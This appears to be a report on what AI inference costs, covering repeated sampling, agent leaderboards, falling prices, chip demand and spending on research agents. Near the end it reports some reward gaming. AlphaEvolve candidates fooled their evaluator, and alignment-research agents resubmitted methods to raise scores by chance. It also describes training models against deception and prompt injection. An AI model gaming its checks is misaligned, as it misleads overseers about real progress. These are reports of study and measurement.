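The fallback turns the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain, with the same programs and at the same cost. Selecting programs with the public examples worked better still, picking a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases that had one. Leaving out the judge also cut the cost by 12–49%, depending on the model. When Yang and colleagues used the judge only to break ties on the public examples, the total was 452, so the judge didn't improve the selection.

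These rules were devised after the original runs, so a fair test would need new programs. But the fallback uses only information that a real user would have, and almost any product would include something like it. The original loss therefore reflects the test software more than the value of drawing three samples.

Extra inference was not the best value under any of the rules. With three programs and the public examples, GLM-5 solved 87 problems at about $0.31 each. Flash solved 99 with one attempt at each, for less than a twentieth of that cost.

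### Why extra planning failed

An agent may be unable to undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, so it can't just make three attempts and keep the best. On the workflows and command-line tasks, Yang and colleagues instead had each model draft two or four plans, choose one, and carry it out once. In the revision method, the model reviewed its progress after every two turns.

Many runs ended before the agent did anything, because the model produced no final plan or wrote tool commands where the software expected a plan or a choice. With two plans, these failures stopped GPT-OSS on 117 of the 160 workflows and MiniMax on 159. MiniMax's average cost fell from $0.094 to $0.001 per task because it started almost none of them. The models could not follow the procedure, so these results don't show whether comparing plans would help a model that could.

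Flash could follow it, and solved 82 workflows with two plans, compared with 78 without. But it solved 34 workflows that it had failed in the direct run and failed 30 that it had solved, so the net gain of four could easily be chance. Regular reviews reduced Flash's score from 78 to 55 and raised its cost by half. This drop is one of the four losses that remain significant after correction. Yang and colleagues do not establish what caused it.

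The stronger model had its largest lead on these tasks. Opus solved 148 of the 160 workflows at $0.097 each, while Flash's best result was 82 at $0.020. On the command line, Opus solved 13 of 30 tasks at $1.93 each. Flash solved three at $0.31, and extra plans did not help it solve more. The other four models solved none.

### Reasoning effort across nine agent benchmarks

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led project that includes Kapoor, tested agents more widely, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark ranged from $13 to over $450. The team left out one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because it would have cost about $20,000.

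The team compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting for four of the models. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. The models date from 2025, and the higher setting gave Anthropic's models a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, far less than current models use. The result is a good reason to test each setting before paying for it, but weak evidence that more reasoning rarely helps agents. In the same data, runs that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks.

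The agent software, often called a scaffold, can affect cost more than the reasoning setting does. Princeton University's *HAL*, the project's website, lists these results among the top three on their benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | o3 with tools | 9.2% | $111 |
| SciCode | o4-mini at low effort, answering directly | 9.2% | $1.74 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general-purpose scaffold | 56.0% | $42 |
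| TAU-bench Airline | o4-mini at high effort, simpler tool-calling scaffold | 56.0% | $11 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use scaffold | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5, SeeAct scaffold | 42.3% | $171 |

Each pair differs in both model and scaffold, so the table can't separate their effects. It does show that a buyer learns little from an accuracy score alone. The ranking also depends on whether you count tokens or dollars. Opus 4.1 was among the best for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but for its cost on only one. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, and a change of that size can reorder a cost ranking without any change in the models.

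The website now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, a separate project, also compares whole agent systems by quality and cost.

One of the last updates to the Princeton leaderboard covered CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published research from its code. Opus 4.1 had the best listed score with the benchmark's own scaffold, 51.1% for $412. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Princeton team raised that score to 95.5% after correcting grading errors by hand, and declared the benchmark solved. The newer model accounts for some of the improvement, but the team reports that Opus 4.5 did far worse with the benchmark's own scaffold.

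## Will the cost of running capable systems stay high?

The most capable models use more and more inference compute, while any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. The cost may therefore stay high for users who need the newest abilities but fall for those who are satisfied with last year's.

### The hourly cost of an agent

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The longest time horizon rose from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours in 2025. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how much of that progress came from higher spending. Over the same seven years, models had grown about 4,000 times larger and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains offset part of the resulting increase in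 cost, but Ord found that few people had even a rough idea of how much remained.

He proposed a measure that allows a direct comparison with wages:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / length of that horizon.

If a model has a two-hour horizon and an attempt at a two-hour task costs $10, its hourly cost is $5, however long the model actually runs. If horizons and task costs both triple, the hourly cost stays the same, and so does the model's price relative to a person's. If task costs grow faster than horizons, the hourly cost rises, and the longest tasks a model can complete may be too expensive to give it.

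Ord calculated each model's best hourly cost from a chart of horizon against cost, which METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. Both axes are logarithmic, so each hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. The lowest hourly cost whose line touches a model's curve is that model's best. METR's total spending can't be used for this calculation because METR wants the best result each model can achieve, so it lets runs continue past the point where more spending helps, sometimes far past it.

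The best rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour:

| Model | Cheaper point on its curve | More expensive point |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour at its best | $13 an hour where the curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour for 2-hour tasks |
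| o3 | $40 an hour at its best | $350 an hour for 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task about $240, so the cost rises roughly 25-fold while the length less than triples. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. If a user can recognise failures and each new attempt is independent, a success takes two attempts on average, which would raise o3's cost to $700 per hour of human work.

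Ord treats a model as saturated once a 10% increase in cost lengthens its horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the horizon would cost about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend depends partly on spending increases that can't continue, and practical use of AI agents will fall further behind that trend.

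Ord points out several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. OpenAI's models look the most expensive, but their prices seem to be estimates based on the older o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. Some models give no answer until the last moment, which makes it hard to tell where their curves level off.

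Dividing the spending limit by the horizon can overstate the hourly cost. The chart shows the horizon each model reaches under a given spending limit per task, and METR estimates that horizon from tasks of many lengths, some much longer than the horizon. Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks for $2 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $20 each, and its horizon is two hours only if its successes on the eight-hour tasks are counted. Reaching that horizon then requires a $20 limit, and dividing $20 by two hours gives $10 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $1 an hour.

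### Larger tasks and larger bills

A rising cost per task does not by itself show that developers are buying performance with inference. Longer tasks take more work for people too. Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the point that the cost of a new capability should be compared with what people would charge for the same task. These invented figures, with human labour at $120 an hour, show why it matters:

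| | Task length | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $4 | 3% |
| New model, case A | 4 hours | $480 | $16 | 3% |
| New model, case B | 4 hours | $480 | $160 | 33% |

In case A, the bill has quadrupled only because the task is four times longer, so the same kind of progress could continue indefinitely without making AI less competitive. Only case B counts as buying performance with inference, because the new model uses ten times as much inference for each hour of human work. Another tenfold increase would make it more than three times as expensive as a person, so this kind of progress soon becomes unaffordable.

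By this standard, the far end of each curve in METR's chart shows bought performance. GPT-5 costs 11% of the human rate on 45-minute tasks and 100% on two-hour tasks. But a buyer can avoid that part of the curve by giving the model shorter tasks. The trend depends on whether each new generation costs a larger share of the human rate at its horizon than the last one did. Ord has too little data to settle this, because his case for rising hourly costs depends heavily on the OpenAI models whose prices are uncertain. Grok 4 came out about a year after the first version of Sonnet 3.5 and had the same best rate, about 0.3% of the human rate.

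If the share does rise, the first systems to match people at a job may cost more than people do. Ord's earlier essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) points out that a developer could then study or demonstrate such systems before anyone had a financial reason to deploy them widely, and that there would be fewer copies. The chips used to train a leading model can run many copies of it, in the millions according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

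### The same performance a year later

Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they were released. Epoch AI objects that such a comparison shows the price of a capability when it first appears, but not how quickly that price falls. It estimates, very roughly, that reaching a fixed level of performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. In its example, an AI can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At those rates, the same job would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

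Several improvements lower the cost of running a capable system. Better training lets a smaller model match an older, larger one. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and models learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Providers also find cheaper ways to serve a model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in a single pass, so the hardware fetches the main model's weights less often. According to Epoch AI, this raises a service's total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

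Epoch's main example is the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, in which the cost of reaching the same score fell about threefold in eight months. That is equivalent to a fall of about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch's range.

Epoch has since published a fuller estimate, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a report from the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting all the tokens it used. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year.

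On the GPQA Diamond science questions, OpenAI's o3 could score 81% for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The price fell by a factor of at least 80 per year, which is far from typical.

The difference arises partly because prices fall fastest just after a capability appears. Pplware reports that prices fall by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, these rates would cut prices by a factor of about 75 at first and less than 5 later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first developer to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, the cost of producing an answer may fall more slowly than its price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains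 priceless* points out.

The rates also vary by type of task, from roughly 7 to 9 times a year on the individual benchmarks for games to 16 to 19 times on those for mathematics. All these figures assume a user who always switches to the cheapest suitable model, which few real customers do. Developers may also train models for the tests themselves, so a small model that matches an older one on a benchmark may be worse at ordinary work. In an earlier reply to Ord, Epoch raised a similar concern about small models trained to imitate larger ones, which tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Epoch also suggested that models below a certain size may never become good general agents.

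### Higher bills for the best score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends in the same data. They multiplied the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks by the lowest archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of running each benchmark at a fixed score changed, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

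| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 times |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 times |

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, setting a new record costs 10 times as much as before.

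Longer tasks can't explain these rising costs, because each benchmark kept the same questions. More inference went into work that would have taken a person the same time, as in case B of Greenblatt's distinction. On GPQA, Gundlach and colleagues found that the models offering the best value improved only about half as fast once cost was held constant. The effect was smaller in mathematics and software. The estimates for record scores are weak evidence, since only seven models set records on GPQA and only five on each of the other two benchmarks.

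A new capability can be very expensive at first, as it was on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high setting in December 2024. Forethought reproduces a chart from ARC Prize in which o3 scores up to 88% and the earlier o1 no more than 32%. To reach its score, o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. ARC Prize has since introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra's best run on it with the standard software cost $26,098. That figure covers the whole test, so it can't be compared directly with o3's cost per task, but large budgets tend to be spent on whichever test is still difficult.

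### How long a buyer has to wait

If the price of a capability falls by a constant factor r each year, the wait until it becomes affordable is

years of waiting = ln(first price / affordable price) / ln(r).

Running o3 at its full horizon costs $350 an hour. If a company will pay $12 an hour, a tenth of the human rate, the price has to fall by a factor of 29. That would take about 2.1 years if prices fall fivefold each year, and 1.5 years if they fall tenfold.

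By the same formula, Ord's prediction of a growing delay would come true if new capabilities arrived at higher and higher hourly costs. If the initial hourly cost stays the same, so does the wait for a new capability to become affordable. If the initial cost doubles every year, the wait grows by ln(2)/ln(r), or four to five months, each year. Rising costs at the frontier could therefore slow the spread of new capabilities even while every existing one gets cheaper.

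This calculation takes its rates from benchmarks of short questions, but agents do long tasks with many tool calls. The closest measurement to that kind of work is for SWE-bench Verified. It rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes both a 32-fold annual fall in cost and a rise. Nobody has yet shown that the cost of agent work falls as quickly as the cost of answering science questions.

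### What price lists show

The average buyer sees prices fall much more slowly than someone who always picks the cheapest model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Measured by following each model's own price, prices fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. This method misses improvements in capability, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

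Zhu's main index therefore estimates the price of a fixed level of capability. In each 13-month window, he fits

log(price) = constant + b × capability + effect of the month,

and the changes in the month's effect give the price trend. By this method, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The whole decline came from better models, since the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

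| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | cheapest way to reach a score, including tokens used | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10 times |
| Zhu | average posted price per token at a fixed capability | 1.7 times |

These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Zhu averages over the whole market and ignores changes in the number of tokens a model needs. The averaging does not explain the whole difference, because even the lowest price per token among models in the top quarter of capability at the start of the period fell by only about 57% a year, a factor of 2.3. The rest probably comes from shorter answers, different periods and different levels of performance.

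An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the decline at a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It also used prices per token, and Epoch now considers it poor evidence because it doesn't account for reasoning models.

The decline in Zhu's data was also uneven, which matters for forecasts. Half of it came in two months in 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a moderate fall or rise. The estimated decline also depends on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models show signs that training data may have included their questions. Removing them hardly changes the ranking of models, but under one method it lowers the estimated decline from 59% to 32% a year.

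Users mainly care about the price of a completed task, which depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. Zhu reported a result for the price per task in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November version. His newer estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of this price range from −0.58 to 0.79, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that he had only one measurement of token counts, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest options, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold decline.

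### Turning a running cost into a training cost

Prices fall partly because developers can train a model on the results of expensive inference. They pay for that inference once, and the new model can then produce similar answers without it.

Forethought describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program started with a neural network that estimated which moves were good and who would win from a given position. It then played 25,000 games against itself, using tree search that called the network thousands of times. Search produced better moves than the network could alone, but required much more computation. Further training taught the network to predict the moves chosen using search and the winner of each game. Without search, the improved network was stronger than the old one, though not quite as strong as the old one with search. Adding search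 to the improved network produced even better games to learn from, and the cycle could start again.

Developers can sample many proofs or programs from a language model, keep those that pass a check, and use them as training text. Researchers call this distillation when a new model learns to imitate a more expensive system. Wang and colleagues' theorem prover, for example, needed far smaller searches after training on proofs it had found.

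Retraining a model on its own best answers can save more compute than it uses. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first worked example writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens to each question. Solving a million practice problems this way takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, and training on the best answers adds 6 × 10²⁰, for a total of 0.3% of the original training compute. If the retrained model does as well with 10 answers as it used to do with 100, it saves 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. After about 1.1 million questions, it has saved as much compute as the practice and retraining used.

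Such a favorable trade-off is plausible only for a narrow type of question whose answers can be reliably checked. Without that check, the developer trains the model on its own mistakes. Forethought suggests that other material, such as essays, could go through several rounds of editing and assessment, but the results would then depend on the quality of the assessment.

Improving a model across the board takes far more training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rate, in which making inference 10 times cheaper takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Part of the fall in prices therefore shifts costs from users to developers. To isolate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many providers can sell at close to cost, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. They attribute the remaining decline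 of about 3.2 times a year on GPQA (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) to better algorithms in a broad sense, including distillation. This figure therefore still includes some progress that came from extra training.

Expensive inference is still needed even with distillation. Each improved model can solve problems that were previously out of range by using long traces and many samples, which makes the first solutions to those problems expensive.

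### Chips and demand

Prices may not fall even if the cost per answer does, because demand could outgrow the supply of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's AI chips could produce, for a model of fixed size, was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. Demand seemed to be growing by a factor of about 10 a year. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple every year.

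The demand figure comes from two indirect measures: the number of tokens Google reports processing and an estimate for all providers by the research group Exponential View. Exponential View's total was about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. Epoch thought that existing chips could handle this load with a trillion-parameter model if prompts were short or medium-length.

Coding agents could change that. Epoch estimated that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's latest chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could supply about 500 million a second with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that agents with long contexts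 already account for most inference traffic.

These estimates are rough because nobody outside the companies knows the sizes of the models that processed the tokens. A tenfold increase in tokens from small models requires much less hardware than the same increase from large ones. Prices also changed during the period, which affects demand.

Supply for agents appears to be growing faster than Epoch estimated in May. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying computing power had grown 2.6 times. The difference implies that each unit of computing power produced about 1.8 times as much agent output as a year earlier. But 4.6 is still less than half of 10. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so new hardware alone would not close the gap.

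Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive if the shortage gets worse. Those models would then be used mainly for valuable work such as coding, and other users would move to smaller models. Anthropic has already lowered usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to use Claude at other times.

Existing capabilities could still get cheaper during such a shortage. If capacity grows 3.4 times a year and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3.2 a year, the world's chips can do about 11 times as much work of the same quality as the year before. That is close to the growth in demand. These gains do little to lower the cost of running the newest models, because those models need the most inference per task and developers have had no time to make their abilities cheaper.

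## What have AI systems spent on research tasks so far?

Research costs are hard to predict because nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed. A research project also produces three separate bills:

- **the agent**: the model calls that plan the work, write code and draft results;
- **the experiments**: chip time for the training runs or other programs that the agent starts;
- **the checking**: whatever it takes to establish that a result is correct and useful, from a proof checker to an expert reviewer.

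A headline cost often covers only the agent.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 for a benchmark, choosing those he thought most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

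Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. These are the results of all its attempts on problems that it tried more than once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

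The cost per solved problem depends on which attempts you count:

| Attempts counted | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official run, with every attempt stopped at $300 | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| Official run, as it actually happened | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

The first two rows differ because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices. Epoch's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high, so failed attempts cost $545–572 each. With the extra money, the model also solved problem 1 for $405, a result Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the official score.

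Failed attempts account for about 98% of the $220,000 spent. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or roughly $330 each. The extra attempts solved only two problems beyond the three solved in the official run, at roughly $90,000 for each additional problem.

Even the $10,000 figure, which Adamczewski and Bloom call the expected cost of a solution, is too uncertain to predict the cost of the next one, because it rests on two successes. If the 68 problems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%, and the cost per solution from about $3,000 to over $80,000.

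The problems also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time but failed in all 172 attempts at the other 56, so its average chance of success on those 56 is probably below 1.7% per attempt. Even at $300 per attempt, the next solution would then cost at least $17,000 on average.

A better model can change the price again. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The page gives no compute cost for the solutions.

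Writing proofs in Lean also adds to the cost. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines formalized a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model that could submit ordinary proofs might solve more problems for the same money, but people would have to check them.

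Epoch points out that the most impressive AI results in mathematics have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. OpenAI did give a cost estimate for the solutions to ten open problems that it announced in August 2026. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. That is about $200 per problem, or up to $400 at GPT-6 Astra's own prices, close to the $330 that Epoch's successful attempts cost. If OpenAI's figure leaves out failed attempts, the total cost could be many times higher.

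### One long attempt or many short ones

A fixed budget can be spent on one long attempt or several short ones. METR compared the two in *RE-Bench* (2024), a set of seven automatically scored machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a GPU. As a baseline, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

The agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, gained little from a longer run. They scored higher when METR divided the time into short runs and kept the best result, which is repeated sampling with the task's own score as the verifier. The Claude agent did best with half-hour runs and the o1-preview agent with two-hour runs, so an eight-hour budget allowed sixteen attempts for Claude and four for o1-preview.

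Human experts made better use of extra time than AI agents did. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they were worse at building on what they had learned.

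An eight-hour agent run used about $120 worth of tokens, while METR paid its experts about $1,850 per attempt. Neither figure includes the cost of running experiments, which required up to six H100 chips on some tasks.

These models are now two years old. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments from 2026 in which newer agents beat experts on tasks of this kind. In one, agents found faster ways to train a small language model, and in another, they improved a method for using weak models to train stronger ones. All these tasks have a fixed score that the agent can try to raise.

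### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), relies entirely on short attempts. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs to make new candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the cycle repeats. The user supplies the evaluator, a description of the problem, and a simple starting program.

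*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports cost figures for an open system of the same type. In a test that involved packing 26 circles into a square, the system beat AlphaEvolve's result using a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, after roughly 900 model calls, at a cost of about $6. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it took only about 400 calls but cost about $35.

Such low totals are possible because checking a circle packing takes only simple geometry. Testing 900 candidate training methods for half an hour each on a GPU would take 450 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost $1,350, compared with $6 for the model calls.

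People also need to monitor the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that some candidates raise their score without making real progress, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator scores incorrectly.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), in small open models. Each candidate solution required a training run. The study covered ten types of behaviour, each measured with three to five benchmarks.

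Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read its notes and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program then scored the model. Each round was a new session, so the agents still worked in short attempts, as in RE-Bench, but could build on earlier ones.

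Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in model calls. They also ran two much larger searches, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, in which the agents tackled ten kinds of behaviour at once. The table estimates the bills for one search of each size, assuming that the $4 rate applies to both and that a GPU costs $3 an hour:

| | Small model, one behaviour | Large model, ten behaviours |
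|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 for up to 48 hours | 12 for 7 days |
| Cost of agents | up to $960 | about $8,000 |
| GPU time | about 75 hours (150 methods, half an hour each) | about 16,000 hours (8 H100s per agent) |
| Cost of GPU time | about $225 | about $48,000 |

The agents cost more than their training runs when the models were small, but with large models the GPUs cost about six times as much as the agents. The GPU figures exclude the chips used to score the models, and the larger GPU figure is based on the assumption that the agents kept their GPUs for the whole week.

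The agents improved the models on all ten behaviours, including on benchmarks they had not seen. People also proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and on those the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, while a human idea could cost up to $1,200 (eight hours at $150 an hour).

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from each trial. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

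More search did not always make the models safer. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the ranking, with another AI model inventing new test conversations. On their ten-point scale, lower scores are safer:

| Behaviour | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | Middle-ranked method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in documents) | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

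Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. This is tentative because only four methods were audited for each behaviour, but it suggests that much of the later search raised benchmark scores without improving behaviour elsewhere. The methods may also have had side effects. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost abilities was too imprecise to reject drops of that size.

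In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The main text does not give the compute used.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no score to improve, giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether a model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate in use. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work.

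Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate credits for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering themselves and ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. The reviewers liked the agents' literature surveys and some minor findings. However, they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and unclear writing.

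One agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%, so a lack of money does not explain the failures. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other abandoned all its initial ideas within 14 hours, then used the remaining days to write a paper arguing that its approach could not work.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They had AI reviewers, and the one built into their software never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Spending more inference on this kind of review can improve a draft only if the agent acts on the main objections.

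Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Nearly all the same problems appeared. Earlier trials of Opus 4.8 without reasoning had produced worse papers, so they tentatively expect more reasoning in each call, but not more time or money, to help.

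Two projects are too few to give a success rate. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members were already sceptical of rapid, runaway AI progress. Still, the results contrast sharply with those of Chen and colleagues, where the same model succeeded when it had benchmarks to guide its search.

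### Paying for the checking

In Epoch's experiment, Lean could check each proof with very little human work, but Bloom had to select the problems and review the 18 formal statements that AI had written. Mathematicians still have to work out which proofs contain important new ideas.

Ordinary written proofs take much more effort to check. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on results that mathematicians have proved but not published. Its second round needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one, and every new system requires the same work.

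Chen and colleagues used AI for most of their checking. Claude models reviewed each method's code before training and later searched the agents' records for cheating. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The $4 an hour for each agent probably doesn't include the model calls for this checking.

People still had to check that each benchmark measured the right thing by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers. With four to six benchmarks for each of the ten behaviours, that comes to 2,000–3,000 items. The agents needed good benchmarks. When they had only one for prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it, but made almost no progress on one related benchmark and got worse on another.

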